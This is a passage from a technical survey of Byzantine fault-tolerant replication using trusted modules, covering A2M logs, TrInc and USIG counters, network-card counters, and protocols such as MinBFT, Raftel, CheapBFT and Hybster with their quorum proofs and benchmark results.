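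Consensus is harder because the timing problem returns without the control channel. The protocols by Correia, Veronese and Lung need a failure detector, a component that guesses which processes have gone silent. A process that has heard from f+1 of the 2f+1 participants may have heard from f faulty ones that all falsely claim the leader is silent. It must therefore wait for every other process it does not suspect, and the detector must eventually stop suspecting correct processes. Later protocols such as MinBFT use trusted logs and counters that are also local, so these protocols still make such timing assumptions about the ordinary network.

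### When only some replicas have modules

Veríssimo's model does not fix the number of wormholes and allows for payload processes that have no access to one, but the 2f+1 protocols require a module in every replica. Wen, Li and colleagues argue in *Breaking Fault Lines* (2027) that this requirement is often unrealistic. Cloud providers offer TEEs only on certain machine types and in certain regions, Intel has dropped SGX from its consumer processors, and large systems replace their hardware gradually.

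They consider n replicas, of which m have a TEE. Up to f replicas may be Byzantine, with or without a TEE, but a TEE keeps working correctly even in a Byzantine replica. Under partial synchrony, they prove that such a system can tolerate f faults exactly when

f < max(n/3, m/2).

In other words, it needs either n ≥ 3f+1 replicas in total or m ≥ 2f+1 replicas with modules.

An attack on a system of 12 replicas shows why having fewer of both is not enough. Suppose eight of the 12 have modules and the system must tolerate four faults. Divide the replicas into three groups of four, A, B and C, with all eight modules in A and B. C is faulty, and the network delays every message between A and B. A cannot tell whether B has crashed, so to tolerate four faults it must decide with the help of C alone. B is in the same position. Since C has no modules, nothing prevents it from supporting one value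 in its messages to A and another in its messages to B, and A and B decide differently as a result.

A ninth module makes this attack impossible. Groups A and B can hold only eight of the replicas with modules, so at least one replica with a module must be in C, and it cannot support both values. The general proof uses the same division, which an attacker can find whenever n ≤ 3f and m ≤ 2f.

With 12 replicas, then, f stays at 3 until nine of them have modules. The table shows how f changes and the sizes of the two kinds of quorum that Wen and colleagues use.

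| Replicas with modules (m), out of 12 | Largest f | TEE-Quorum | Mixed-Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

An operator who upgrades the machines one at a time gains no fault tolerance from the first eight upgrades. The bound matches the better of two simple strategies. The operator can ignore the modules and run an ordinary protocol on all n replicas, or let only the m replicas with modules vote and have the rest follow the result. No mixture of the two can tolerate more faults. Nine replicas with modules would tolerate four faults on their own, so the other three add nothing to f.

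Mixing replicas with and without trusted modules can still make a protocol faster, but the protocol must be designed carefully. Wen and colleagues cite MFT, an earlier protocol for partly equipped systems that needed 3f+2 replicas, one more than a system with no modules.

### Two kinds of quorum in Raftel

Wen and colleagues' own protocol, Raftel, builds on HotStuff and accepts either of two quorums at every step. A TEE-Quorum contains only replicas with modules, and its size is the larger of ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 (a majority of those replicas) and f + 1. A Mixed-Quorum is any n − f replicas. The leader sends its messages to the replicas with modules first and uses whichever quorum forms sooner.

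This is safe only if any two quorums share a replica that will not vote twice, either because it is correct or because it has a module. Take 12 replicas with nine modules and f = 4:

- Two TEE-Quorums of five, drawn from the same nine replicas, share at least one.
- A TEE-Quorum of five and a Mixed-Quorum of eight add up to 13 votes from 12 replicas, so they share at least one replica, and it has a module.
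- Two Mixed-Quorums of eight share at least four replicas. Only three replicas lack modules, so at least one of the four has one.

When n ≥ 3f+1, two Mixed-Quorums overlap in a correct replica, just as PBFT's quorums do.

A leader with a module can issue only one valid proposal per term, so Raftel skips the voting phases that protect against conflicting proposals. If the leader has no module, Raftel runs all of HotStuff's phases. Each module also records the latest block of requests that its replica has prepared, and signs a report of that block for the next leader. This stops a faulty host from reporting an older block when the leader changes, which non-equivocation alone does not prevent.

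### How Raftel performed

Wen and colleagues ran Raftel on up to 97 cloud machines with Intel SGX, using blocks of 400 transactions. They compared it with HotStuff, which uses no trusted hardware, and with Damysus and Achilles, which require a TEE in every replica. For the main comparison, they chose Raftel's best case, with n = 3f+1, m = f+1 and a leader that has a module. At f = 32, Raftel then needs 97 replicas, 33 of them with modules. Achilles tolerates the same number of faults with 65 replicas, but all 65 need modules.

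In an emulated wide-area network with a 100-millisecond round trip, Raftel processed up to 625 transactions per second with a latency below 670 milliseconds. It processed up to 308 more transactions per second than HotStuff, roughly double the throughput, and its latency was 61% lower at f = 32. Chained-Raftel, a variant that overlaps the processing of successive blocks, was slightly faster than Raftel but had 19% lower throughput than Achilles. Wen and colleagues attribute this gap to the extra replicas, since the leader must send every proposal to all 3f+1 replicas even when it needs only f+1 votes.

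On a local network, Chained-Raftel reached 67,500 transactions per second at f = 32, 5.4 times HotStuff's throughput and 1.37 times that of Damysus. Achilles reached 79,000. The basic version of Raftel was generally slower than Damysus there, because saving a phase matters less when messages arrive almost immediately. With the Redis data store running on top and f = 8, HotStuff reached at most 44 operations per second, Raftel 84, Chained-Raftel 92 and Achilles 95.

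The best case is fragile because, with m = f+1, a TEE-Quorum needs a vote from every replica that has a module. If one of them is silent, the protocol returns to quorums of 2f+1. The modules also don't improve fault tolerance here, since 3f+1 replicas can survive f faults without them. The main results therefore show how much a few modules can speed up an ordinary system, but do not cover a partly equipped system that uses its modules to tolerate more faults.

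A separate test on a local network compared the two optimisations. Raftel ran slightly faster with a TEE leader and too few modules for a TEE-Quorum than with enough modules and an ordinary leader, so skipping a phase improved speed slightly more than needing fewer votes. Without any modules, Raftel performed about as well as HotStuff.

Wen and colleagues also crashed the leader in a system of 25 replicas with a two-second timeout. After the crash, throughput took 3.3 seconds to recover when the leader had a module and 3.7 seconds when it did not. They did not test replicas that equivocate, reasoning that Raftel handles them as conventional protocols do.

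Running the trusted code inside SGX rather than outside it reduced throughput by 3% to 6%. This figure excludes the overhead of protecting a module's memory against rollback attacks, in which an attacker restarts the module from an old saved state. Wen and colleagues exclude such attacks from their model and expect separate mechanisms to handle them, with some additional storage or cryptography.

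## Trusted logs and trusted counters

Without a private network between the modules, a 2f+1 protocol needs a local module that binds each message to a number and never binds two different messages to the same number. Researchers have built this module as a log, which keeps a hash of each message, and as a counter, which keeps only the last number it used. Either way, the module returns a signed statement of the binding, called an attestation or a certificate, and the host sends it with the message. This statement covers a single message, whereas remote attestation reports which code a machine has loaded.

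### A2M, a trusted log

The module in the 2007 design by Chun and colleagues is Attested Append-Only Memory, or A2M. It gives each host a set of numbered logs. Every entry has a position, a value (usually the hash of a message) and a digest that summarises the log up to that point. The module stores only the most recent stretch of each log, from a low position L to a high position H. It offers five operations:

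- append(q, x) adds the value x to log q at the next free position.
- lookup(q, n, z) returns a signed statement of what position n holds. If it holds nothing, the statement gives the reason: the position is still unused, the host skipped it, or the module has since deleted it.
- end(q, z) returns the same kind of statement for the last entry.
- truncate(q, n) deletes all entries before position n to free memory.
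- advance(q, n, d, x) jumps ahead to position n, stores x there and marks the positions in between as skipped.

No operation overwrites an entry, and deleting one does not make its position available again.

When the host appends x, the module computes the new digest as

d_H = h(H ‖ x ‖ d_(H−1)), with d_0 = 0,

where h is a hash function and ‖ joins values end to end. Each digest depends on the one before it, so a change to any entry would change every later digest. Two servers with the same digest at the same position therefore have the same history, and a peer can check this by comparing two short values. The exception is advance, which takes the previous digest d from the host instead of from the log. A replica needs this when it recovers from a checkpoint and lacks part of the history. After such a jump, matching digests no longer prove that two logs agree about earlier positions.

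The z in lookup and end is a nonce, a random number that the verifier chooses and the module includes in its signed answer. Suppose clients a and b share a file server. Client a writes a file, and the server then shows b a copy of the log without that write. Every signature in the shortened log is genuine, so b cannot tell that the write is missing. With A2M, b sends a fresh nonce and asks for the end of the log. An answer containing the nonce must have been created after b's request, so its digest covers a's write. The shortened log does not produce that digest, so b rejects the log.

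Verifiers must also know in advance which key and which log a server uses for each purpose. Otherwise the server could keep two logs and answer some peers from one and the rest from the other.

### Two ways of adding the log to PBFT

In the earlier four-replica example, the faulty replicas r1 and r2 got r0 to commit client a's request as number 1 and r3 to commit client b's as number 1. Chun and colleagues designed two variants of PBFT that prevent clients from receiving these conflicting results.

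A2M-PBFT-E protects only the replies to clients (E stands for execution). Each replica appends the requests it executes to its trusted log and attaches the log's attestation to its reply. The client waits for 2f+1 matching replies instead of PBFT's f+1, or three when there are four replicas. The faulty pair can still mislead r0 and r3 into different histories, but each faulty replica can log only one request at position 1. If both log a's request, client a gets its three replies, while client b can get only one, from r3. The service may then stop, but it does not give the clients contradictory answers. An operator can find the point where the histories diverged, repair the replicas and restart.

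With 3f+1 replicas, this variant is safe and live if at most f replicas are faulty. If between f+1 and 2f are faulty, it is still safe but may halt. Chun and colleagues suggest it for services such as high-volume banking, where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

A2M-PBFT-EA also protects the agreement between replicas. Each replica must log every protocol message before sending it, and the others ignore messages without an attestation. If r1 and r2 have used slot 1 of their logs to support a's request, they cannot produce attestations supporting b's request there, so r3 never commits it. This allows quorums of f+1 and a total of 2f+1 replicas. Because the quorums are smaller, the protocol loses all guarantees when more than f replicas are faulty. Two faulty replicas are enough to cause this in a group of three, whereas a group of four running A2M-PBFT-E would still be safe.

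A replica is allowed to vote again on the same request after the leader changes, so the slot number combines the view number v, which identifies the current leader's term, with the request number n. One suggested layout uses the first 64 bits for v and the remaining 96 for n.

The log also helps prevent a replica from concealing its old votes when the leader changes. Before the change, the replicas run an extra round to create a shared nonce, which each replica then uses to prove what its latest entries are. Each replica also advances its log of commit messages to the end of the old view, so its module cannot certify another commit vote for that view, even if the replica is faulty.

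Chun and colleagues measured the overhead by compiling a small program on a replicated file system. With MACs, A2M-PBFT-E took 1.8% longer than PBFT and A2M-PBFT-EA took 4.1% longer. With signatures, the two protocols took 47.5% and 118.4% longer. The low figures depend on a very fast module. In these tests the log was a software library inside the replica's process, with an artificial delay of one microsecond per call. When the researchers raised the delay to one millisecond, about the time needed to call another machine on a local network, A2M-PBFT-EA's time rose from 30 seconds to 193. Grouping calls reduced this to 102 seconds. Their implementation of A2M-PBFT-EA did not include the leader change.

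### TrInc, a trusted counter

In *TrInc*, Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009) replaced the log with a counter. They argued that tamper-resistant storage is expensive, and that a log with limited space may need truncating when the protocol cannot allow it. Their module, a "trinket", needs no access to the host's memory, so it can be as simple as a USB device. It has a unique identity I, a private key and a certificate from its manufacturer. Each of its counters has an identity i, a current value c and, optionally, a secret key K shared with other trinkets.

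To bind a message, the host computes the message's hash h, chooses a new counter value c′ and calls Attest(i, c′, h). The trinket then does the following:

1. It checks that counter i exists.
2. It reads the counter's current value c and its key K.
3. It checks that c ≤ c′, and stops if the host has asked for a lower value.
4. It signs the values I, i, c, c′ and h, using K if the counter has a shared key and the trinket's private key if not.
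5. It puts the signed attestation in a short queue and drops the oldest one. If the host loses power before saving an attestation, it can retrieve it from this queue.
6. It sets the counter to c′.
7. It returns the attestation.

The check in step 3 allows c′ to equal c, so that a host can prove its counter's current value without using up a number. This is why the trinket signs both the old and the new value. Suppose a host binds message x to 6 by moving its counter from 5 to 6, then calls Attest again with the value 6 and the hash of y. If attestations contained only the new value, the host would have genuine attestations for both x and y with the number 6. Instead, the attestation for x contains (5, 6) and the one for y contains (6, 6). Receivers treat a message as bound to a number only if the counter rose, so the attestation for y proves only that the counter stands at 6. If y is a nonce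 from a peer, the attestation also proves to that peer that the value is fresh.

The old value also shows which numbers were skipped. An attestation with the pair (6, 9) shows that no message will ever have number 7 or 8. Levin and colleagues describe each attestation that raises the counter as covering the interval (c, c′], and no two intervals from the same counter overlap. A host cannot get around this by deleting a counter and recreating it from zero, because the trinket gives every new counter an identity it has never used before.

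This design is close to minimal. Levin and colleagues show that a module attesting n messages needs at least log₂ n bits of memory, or about 20 bits for a million messages. With less memory, it would have to sign two different messages from the same internal state, so that state could not record whether it had already signed one of them.

Two TrInc counters are enough to reproduce an A2M log. One tracks the log's highest position and the other its lowest. Appending an entry takes one call to Attest, and the host keeps the entries and their attestations in ordinary memory. Levin and colleagues built the log with both TrInc and A2M on a smartcard attached to a PC. An append took 188 milliseconds with TrInc and 552 with A2M. A successful lookup took 0.012 milliseconds with TrInc, which does not need the card for successful lookups, and 304 with A2M. Only truncation was slower with TrInc, at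 188 milliseconds against 29.

A single call to Attest that raised the counter took 129 milliseconds with a shared key and 230 with the private key, which is very long for a protocol that needs an attestation for every message. On the PC itself, the cryptography alone took 0.017 and 8.6 milliseconds, respectively. Levin and colleagues say such hardware is slow because it was designed for a few operations while a computer starts up.

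A counter also prevents a lie only if the lie would require two messages with the same number. Levin and colleagues illustrate this with BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which a peer can benefit from hiding some of its pieces. Suppose each peer must attest to a list of its pieces, using the length of the list as the counter value. Mallory receives piece a from Alice and attests to the list {a} with number 1. She then receives b from Bob and c from Charlie, and sends both of them the same attestation, for the list {b, c} with number 2. She has hidden a without giving two attestations the same number. To prevent this, each attestation must also name the piece just received. Mallory then needs separate attestations for Bob and Charlie, so her count must reach 3 and her list must include a.

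### USIG, a counter that chooses its own numbers

The module that Veronese and colleagues designed for their protocol MinBFT is simpler still. The Unique Sequential Identifier Generator, or USIG, has two functions:

- createUI(m) raises the counter by one and returns a certificate binding the new value to message m.
- verifyUI(PK, UI, m) checks whether the certificate UI is valid for m, where PK is the public key of the USIG that issued it.

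The module guarantees three properties even on a compromised server. It never assigns the same identifier to two messages (uniqueness), it never assigns an identifier lower than an earlier one (monotonicity), and each identifier directly follows the previous one (sequentiality). TrInc does not guarantee sequentiality, because its host may skip numbers.

Veronese and colleagues built USIG with two kinds of certificate. One uses a signature, which any machine can check with the public key. The other uses an HMAC, a MAC based on a hash function, with a secret key that all the modules share. Ordinary MACs do not convince third parties, but here the key never leaves the modules, and each module issues certificates only in its own name. An HMAC certificate therefore works like a signature for anyone whose module holds the key, as Levin and colleagues point out for TrInc's shared-key attestations.

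Because the modules share a key, replicas must call their module to check certificates as well as to create them, and clients without a module cannot check them at all. An attacker who extracts the key from one module can forge certificates from all the others, whereas if each module has its own private key, a stolen key compromises only that module.

The HMAC version is much faster. It took 0.008 milliseconds to create a certificate and 0.007 to check one, not counting the time to reach the module, while 1024-bit RSA signatures took 10.7 and 0.58 milliseconds. Signatures can still be the better choice if reaching the module is slow, because replicas can check them without using the module.

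USIG is simple enough to run on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs. Veronese and colleagues had the chip sign a record of its own commands, including the one that incremented its counter. Each createUI call took 797 milliseconds, and the chip allowed only about one increment every 3.5 seconds.

| | A2M | TrInc | USIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in the module | Recent entries and digests of every log, keys | One value per counter, a count of counters created, a short queue, keys | One counter, keys |
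| Operations | 5 | 7, mainly Attest | 2 |
| Choice of number | Next position, or a higher one chosen by the host | Current value or any higher one, chosen by the host | Always the next number |
| Proof of the latest state | lookup or end with a nonce | Attest with an unchanged value and a nonce | No separate operation |

The designers disagree about how much the difference in size matters for verification. Veronese and colleagues consider a log that can grow, be searched and be truncated needlessly hard to verify, and say they can conceive of nothing simpler than a counter. Chun and colleagues had already argued that a hardware version of A2M should be easy to build because it needs only a short buffer and no network access. They also value the log because it lets peers compare whole histories. USIG's smaller design leaves more checking to the replicas that receive its certificates.

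### Detecting conflicts and preventing them

A faulty leader can obtain USIG certificates for two conflicting proposals, but USIG gives them different numbers. Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *Vivisecting the Dissection*, therefore distinguish protocols that detect equivocation from those that prevent it.

MinBFT detects it. Suppose a faulty leader proposes request x for a certain place in the order and receives number 47 from its module. It later proposes y for the same place and receives number 55. Both certificates are genuine. However, the other replicas process the leader's messages strictly in numerical order and stop at any gap:

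- A replica that receives every message accepts x at 47 and discovers the conflict at 55.
- A replica that never receives message 47 stops after 46, so it does not process y.
- A replica that never receives message 55 accepts x and stops after 54.

The leader can delay some replicas by withholding messages, but it cannot make any correct replica accept y in place of x.

A2M-PBFT-EA prevents equivocation by fixing in advance which number belongs to which step. In a simplified version, the number is 1,000 times the view number plus the request number, so the leader's proposal for request 7 in view 2 must have number 2007. Once the module has certified x as 2007, it cannot certify y with the same number. If the leader has y certified as 2008, the other replicas reject it as a proposal for request 7, because 2008 belongs to request 8. They can check this without seeing any of the leader's other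 messages. Raftel, the protocol for partly equipped systems by Wen and colleagues, also prevents equivocation. Its module labels each message with a view and a protocol phase, and this label can only move forward.

Detecting equivocation needs only the simplest module, but one missing message delays every message its sender certified afterwards. Preventing it avoids this delay, but the module must let the host choose numbers. A replica that certifies number 2009 before 2008 can then never use 2008, so A2M-PBFT-EA requires correct replicas to handle one request at a time. Bessani and colleagues note that either approach can use a log or a counter. Hybster, for example, prevents equivocation with counters.

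Both approaches fail if replicas disagree about which counter the leader is using. Even if every counter works correctly, a faulty leader could create two, bind request T to value 1 on one and T′ to value 1 on the other, and show each to a different replica. Bessani and colleagues, several of whom worked on USIG or Hybster, raise this problem against two rival protocols, Flexi-BFT and Flexi-ZZ, whose published descriptions do not make clear how replicas agree on the current counter. Hybster avoids the problem by including the view number, which all the replicas already know, in each certificate's identifier.

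### Hacked machines and malicious owners

Where the module should run depends on who might attack it. Chun and colleagues describe two situations. In what they call the faulty application model, the owner is honest but an outsider has broken into the machine's software. In the faulty operator model, the owner makes the machine misbehave deliberately. They consider five places to put A2M:

| Where A2M runs | Hacked machine, honest owner | Malicious owner |
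|---|---|---|
| Separate service from a trusted provider | Survives | Survives |
| Isolated software process | Survives | Fails |
| Its own virtual machine | Survives | Fails |
| Hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines | Survives | Fails |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Survives | Survives |

The three software options fail against a malicious owner because the owner controls the layer that is supposed to isolate the module. They work against an outside attacker only if that layer has no exploitable bug. A separate service avoids both problems, but every call must cross a network.

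A bank that owns all its replicas can reasonably plan for hacked machines and use one of the software options. If several companies each run one replica, any of them might cheat, so they need a module from a third party they all trust, such as a hardware manufacturer.

Tamper-resistant hardware has limits too. Chun and colleagues expect it to withstand an owner with electrical probes, except for attacks too expensive to be realistic in most situations. Veronese and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their TPM version resists a malicious administrator but not physical attacks. TEEs are meant to resist a hostile operating system, but a malicious owner is well placed to try side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from effects such as timing) and rollback attacks. Wen and colleagues, for instance, exclude both from their model.

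### Counters in network cards

*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) puts the counter in a programmable network card. Cloud servers have different processors with different TEEs, but a card can offer the same interface on all of them. The card already handles every message, so it can certify messages as it sends them.

As a message passes from the host's memory to the network, the card attaches an HMAC computed from the message, the next number for that connection and the card's identity. The receiving card recomputes the HMAC and checks that the number is the one it expects next before delivering the message to its host. The hardware therefore does the check for gaps that MinBFT leaves to the replica's software.

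Each connection has its own numbering, so the numbering alone would not stop a sender from sending two peers different messages under the same number. To broadcast a message, the sender has its card certify it once and sends that certified copy to every peer.

The trusted part of the card has 2,114 lines of code, compared with about 2.3 million when a whole operating system runs inside a protected virtual machine. Giantsidi and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated prover, to verify on a model of the card's protocols that a card accepts only messages sent by a genuine card, in the order they were sent, with no gaps or repeats. Users still have to trust the card's manufacturer and the company that supplies the circuit design.

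Certifying a short message on a real card took 23 microseconds, including 16 to move data between the host and the card. This was at least twice as fast as using an Intel or AMD TEE, and thousands of times faster than Levin and colleagues' smartcard. Giantsidi and colleagues did not have enough cards for all three servers, so they imitated the card's delays in software when testing complete systems. In these tests, a 2f+1 protocol replicating a simple counter performed four to six times better than versions using the TEEs. Giantsidi and colleagues did not cover changes of leader.

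They also rebuilt A2M in the same emulated set-up, using a log of 9.3 gigabytes. A version that kept the whole log inside an SGX enclave added 380,000 entries per second, against 158,000 for the card-based version. The card-based version, which keeps its log in ordinary memory as TrInc does, handled 257 million lookups per second. The enclave version handled 3.8 million, because the enclave had only 94 megabytes of protected memory.

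## Replication protocols that run on trusted counters

A trusted counter only numbers messages. The protocol that uses it must turn those numbers into a single order of requests and preserve that order when a leader fails. MinBFT, which Veronese and colleagues built on USIG, does this with 2f+1 replicas and two rounds of messages between them, one round fewer than PBFT. Several later protocols keep its general scheme but change when replicas execute a request, how many replicas take part, or how they number messages and count votes.

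### One request through MinBFT

In an example system of three replicas, r0, r1 and r2, one may be faulty. The leader of view v is replica v mod 3, so r0 leads view 0. Each replica's module has its own counter, which stands at 46 in r0, 29 in r1 and 35 in r2.

1. A client signs request x, which includes the client's own sequence number, and sends it to all three replicas.
2. r0 has its module certify x, which moves the counter to 47. It sends the others a PREPARE message containing the view number, x and the certificate.
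3. r1 checks that r0 leads the current view, that the client's signature and r0's certificate are valid, and that it has already processed r0's message 46. It then sends everyone a COMMIT message, which contains x and r0's certificate. Its own module certifies this message as number 30. r2 does the same with number 36.
4. A replica accepts x when it has valid COMMITs from f+1 replicas, which here means two. It can execute x at once, because it has already executed every request with a lower number.
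5. Each replica sends the client its result, and the client accepts a result that two replicas agree on.

In this run, r0's PREPARE also counts as its COMMIT, a shortcut that *CheapBFT* (Kapitza, Behl and colleagues, 2012) describes for a closely related protocol. With f = 1, r1 therefore has enough votes as soon as it receives r0's message and adds its own.

r0's certificate takes the place of PBFT's extra round, in which the replicas compare the proposals they received from the leader.

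### What a faulty leader can try

In MinBFT, the number on the leader's proposal is also the request's place in the order, so two requests can never have the same place. Behl, Distler and Kapitza point out in *Hybrids on Steroids* (2017) that this prevents equivocation in proposals, but that MinBFT only detects equivocation in other messages.

If r0 is faulty, it can still try several things:

- **Two proposals.** r0 sends x only to r1 and y only to r2, hoping that each will execute a different request next. Its module has certified x as 47 and must certify y as 48. r1 accepts x. r2 cannot process y yet, because it has not seen message 47. When r1's COMMIT arrives, it contains x and r0's certificate, so r2 processes x and then y. r2's COMMIT for y lets r1 catch up in the same way.
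- **A proposal withheld from one replica.** r0 sends x to r1 but not to r2. r2 again learns of x from r1's COMMIT and sends its own COMMIT.
- **A proposal withheld from everyone.** r0 certifies x as 47, keeps it, and sends only message 48. r1 and r2 both wait for 47. They have the client's request directly from the client, so their timers eventually expire and they replace r0.
- **A skipped number.** USIG cannot skip a number, but r0 can waste one by certifying a message that it never sends. r1 and r2 stop at the gap, just as they do when r0 withholds a proposal.
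- **The same request twice.** r0 proposes x as both 47 and 48. The correct replicas accept both proposals but execute x only once, because they record the latest sequence number they have executed for each client.

r0 also cannot invent a request, since it cannot forge the client's signature. Its remaining power is to delay the service until the others replace it.

### Replacing the leader without losing a request

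A new leader has to find every request that any correct replica may have executed, even if a faulty replica tries to leave its old votes out of its report. MinBFT therefore makes each replica report every message its module has certified since the last checkpoint.

Checkpoints keep these reports from going back to the start of the service. At regular intervals, each replica sends a certified hash of its state. When f+1 replicas have sent matching hashes, at least one of those replicas is correct, so all replicas can discard the older messages.

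The view change then works as follows:

1. A replica starts a timer when it receives a client's request and stops it when it accepts the request. If the timer expires, the replica asks the others to change the leader.
2. When a replica has f+1 such requests, it stops accepting messages from the old view. It sends a VIEW-CHANGE message with proof of its latest checkpoint and a list of every certified message it has sent since then. Its module certifies the VIEW-CHANGE too.
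3. The other replicas check the list. Its numbers must have no gaps, and the highest must be exactly one below the number on the VIEW-CHANGE itself. If the list is empty, the VIEW-CHANGE must directly follow the replica's checkpoint message.
4. The new leader collects valid VIEW-CHANGE messages from f+1 replicas. From them it works out which requests the old view had prepared or accepted, and sends this set in a NEW-VIEW message along with the VIEW-CHANGE messages themselves.
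5. Every replica repeats the calculation. If the result matches, it executes the requests it has missed and starts the new view.

Suppose r1 is faulty and r0 is correct. Both have executed x, and the client has received their matching replies. r1's last checkpoint message was number 29, and its COMMIT for x was number 30. Neither r0's PREPARE nor r1's COMMIT has reached r2. The network now cuts off r0, r2's timer expires, and r1 and r2 both request a new leader. The next leader is r1, which tries to hide x.

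r1's VIEW-CHANGE must have number 31, since its module has already used 30. If r1 leaves message 30 out of its list, r2 sees a gap and rejects the report. If r1 includes it, r2 learns about x and its place in the order. r1 can also refuse to send a VIEW-CHANGE at all, but then r2 has only its own and must wait for r0's, which reports x. In every case x survives.

A faulty replica can produce two different VIEW-CHANGE messages, but they must have different numbers. Correct replicas process them in numerical order, so they reach the same conclusion.

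After a view change, the new leader's module numbers the proposals. Its counter may be at any value, so the first proposal in the new view takes the number after the one on the NEW-VIEW message. If the new leader does not act in time, the replicas move to the next leader and double the timeout on each further attempt, so that a slow network does not make them replace leaders forever.

### MinBFT against PBFT

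Veronese and colleagues compared the protocols with f = 1, using three machines for MinBFT and four for PBFT. The operations did nothing, and the tests included no faults or view changes. MinBFT ran in Java with USIG in a separate virtual machine, while the original PBFT ran in C. To separate the effect of the language, the researchers also wrote PBFT's normal operation in Java.

On a local network, MinBFT took 2.3 milliseconds to answer a single request, compared with 0.4 for the original PBFT and 1.8 for a Java version of PBFT. Most of the gap between MinBFT and the original PBFT came from the Java implementation. MinBFT's peak throughput was 10% higher than the original PBFT's, which Veronese and colleagues attribute to fewer replicas and fewer messages. However, under heavy load MinBFT grouped up to 200 requests into one round of agreement and PBFT up to 70, so the throughput comparison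 does not isolate the effect of the trusted counter.

The researchers added network delays to imitate replicas at different sites. Once the delay exceeded two milliseconds, MinBFT responded faster than PBFT because it needs fewer message steps.

Isolating the counter in a virtual machine reduced MinBFT's throughput by 16% compared with running it unprotected inside the replica. With USIG on a TPM chip, MinBFT took 1.6 seconds to answer a request. It still reached 23,404 operations per second by ordering more than 20,000 requests each time the chip allowed its counter to increase.

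### MinZyzzyva: executing before agreeing

Veronese and colleagues also adapted Zyzzyva, a protocol in which replicas execute requests speculatively, before they know that the others have accepted the same order. Their version, MinZyzzyva, requires 2f+1 replicas instead of 3f+1.

The leader numbers a request and sends it to the other replicas. Each of them checks that the number is the next one, executes the request and answers the client, adding a certificate from its own module. What happens next depends on how many matching answers the client receives:

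- With answers from all 2f+1 replicas, the request is complete.
- With between f+1 and 2f answers, the client combines them into a certificate and sends it to the replicas. The request is complete once f+1 replicas acknowledge the certificate.
- With fewer than f+1 answers, the client sends the request to every replica. They pass it to the leader and replace the leader if it does not respond.

A new leader might omit a request that only some replicas have executed. Those replicas must then undo it without rolling back their trusted counters. This cannot happen to a completed request. If all 2f+1 replicas executed it, any f+1 reports include one from a correct replica. If only f+1 executed it, at least one of them is among the f+1 that report, and the numbering prevents that replica from hiding the request, even if it is faulty.

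Speculation saves a message step, but clients have to check the certificates, so MinZyzzyva must use the slower, signature-based version of USIG. It took 2.9 milliseconds to answer a request on a local network but reached about 30,000 operations per second, the highest throughput in the comparison. With network delays and f = 1, it answered no faster than MinBFT, because a MinBFT replica can execute a request almost as soon as the leader's proposal arrives. MinBFT should lose this advantage at higher f, because a replica then needs votes from at least three replicas.

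### CheapBFT: keeping f replicas passive

When f = 1, the client needs only two matching replies, so the third replica does work that matters only if something goes wrong. CheapBFT, by Kapitza and colleagues, avoids this work. It still needs 2f+1 machines, but in normal operation only f+1 active replicas order and execute requests. The other f are passive and do much less work. They only receive the resulting changes to the service's state and apply a change when all f+1 active replicas have sent the same one.

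The active replicas use PREPARE and COMMIT messages like those in MinBFT, but each needs a COMMIT from every active replica, so a single silent or faulty replica stops progress. Any client or replica that suspects a fault can send a PANIC message, which makes the replicas switch to MinBFT.

To switch safely, they must agree on what has already happened. An active replica other than the old leader takes charge and writes an abort history. For each request since the last checkpoint, this history contains the strongest evidence the replica has:

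- COMMITs from all active replicas, which prove that the request was final.
- Only its own COMMIT, which means that another replica may have executed the request.
- The request alone, which means that no correct replica can have executed it.

One replica can write this history alone, even if it is faulty, because a request becomes final only after every active replica, including the writer, has certified a COMMIT for it. If the writer leaves out its own COMMIT, the others see a gap in its counter values and reject the history. Once f+1 replicas have accepted a history, they all process it and start MinBFT from the same state. If no acceptable history arrives in time, f+1 replicas can pass the task to another active replica.

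MinBFT then runs for a fixed number of requests before the replicas return to the protocol that uses fewer resources. If the fault persists, they switch again and stay with MinBFT for longer. A malicious client can force unnecessary switches by repeatedly sending PANIC messages. This wastes resources but does not threaten safety, and an administrator can revoke the client's access.

CheapBFT's trusted counter runs on a programmable chip on a PCI card, with about 21,500 lines of trusted code. It certifies a message in 57 microseconds, or about 17,500 per second. Kapitza and colleagues ran their version of MinBFT with the same card, so their comparison is more informative than one between published figures. With f = 1 and empty requests, CheapBFT processed more than 72,000 requests per second, 14% more than MinBFT. For the same amount of work, its replicas used 24% less processor time and sent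 31% less data.

The savings depend on what the service does. With 4-kilobyte requests, CheapBFT sent half as much data as MinBFT because clients did not send requests to a passive replica. With 4-kilobyte replies and empty requests, it sent only 2% less. When Kapitza and colleagues forced a switch just before a checkpoint, when the history was longest, the service paused for up to 254 milliseconds.

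### Hybster: numbers that identify the step

MinBFT requires replicas to report every certified message, including VIEW-CHANGE messages. If several attempts to replace the leader fail, each replica therefore has to include its earlier VIEW-CHANGE messages in the next one. Under partial synchrony, nobody knows in advance how many attempts the replicas will need. Behl and colleagues note that the messages may therefore outgrow the available memory. A2M-PBFT-EA has a similar problem, because a replica must prove for each failed attempt that it took no part in ordering requests.

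Like A2M-PBFT-EA, the Hybster protocol gives each step a fixed number made up of the view and the order number. A proposal for order number 51 in view 0 must have the counter value [0|51], and any value in view 1 is higher than every value in view 0. Hybster keeps MinBFT's two rounds of messages.

When a replica leaves view 0, its VIEW-CHANGE message moves the counter to [1|0], so the replica can no longer vote in view 0. The certificate also contains the old counter value. If that was [0|51], the replica must include every proposal up to 51 that its latest checkpoint does not cover.

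This leaves a loophole when a view change fails. Suppose r0 and a faulty r1 have executed x at [0|51], and r2 has received no message about it. r1 creates its VIEW-CHANGE for view 1 but sends it to nobody, then creates another for view 2. The second certificate shows only a move from [1|0] to [2|0], so r1 can claim it never voted in view 0.

In MinBFT, r1 would have to reveal its earlier messages. Hybster lets r1 hide them but ensures that a correct replica already has their contents. r2 will not support view 2 until it has VIEW-CHANGE messages for view 1 from f+1 replicas, so it needs one from r0 or r1 besides its own. r0 is correct and reports x, and r1 must include x in its message because its certificate shows the old value [0|51]. r2 therefore receives x before it moves on and repeats it in its later VIEW-CHANGE messages, so no replica has to keep an ever-growing history.

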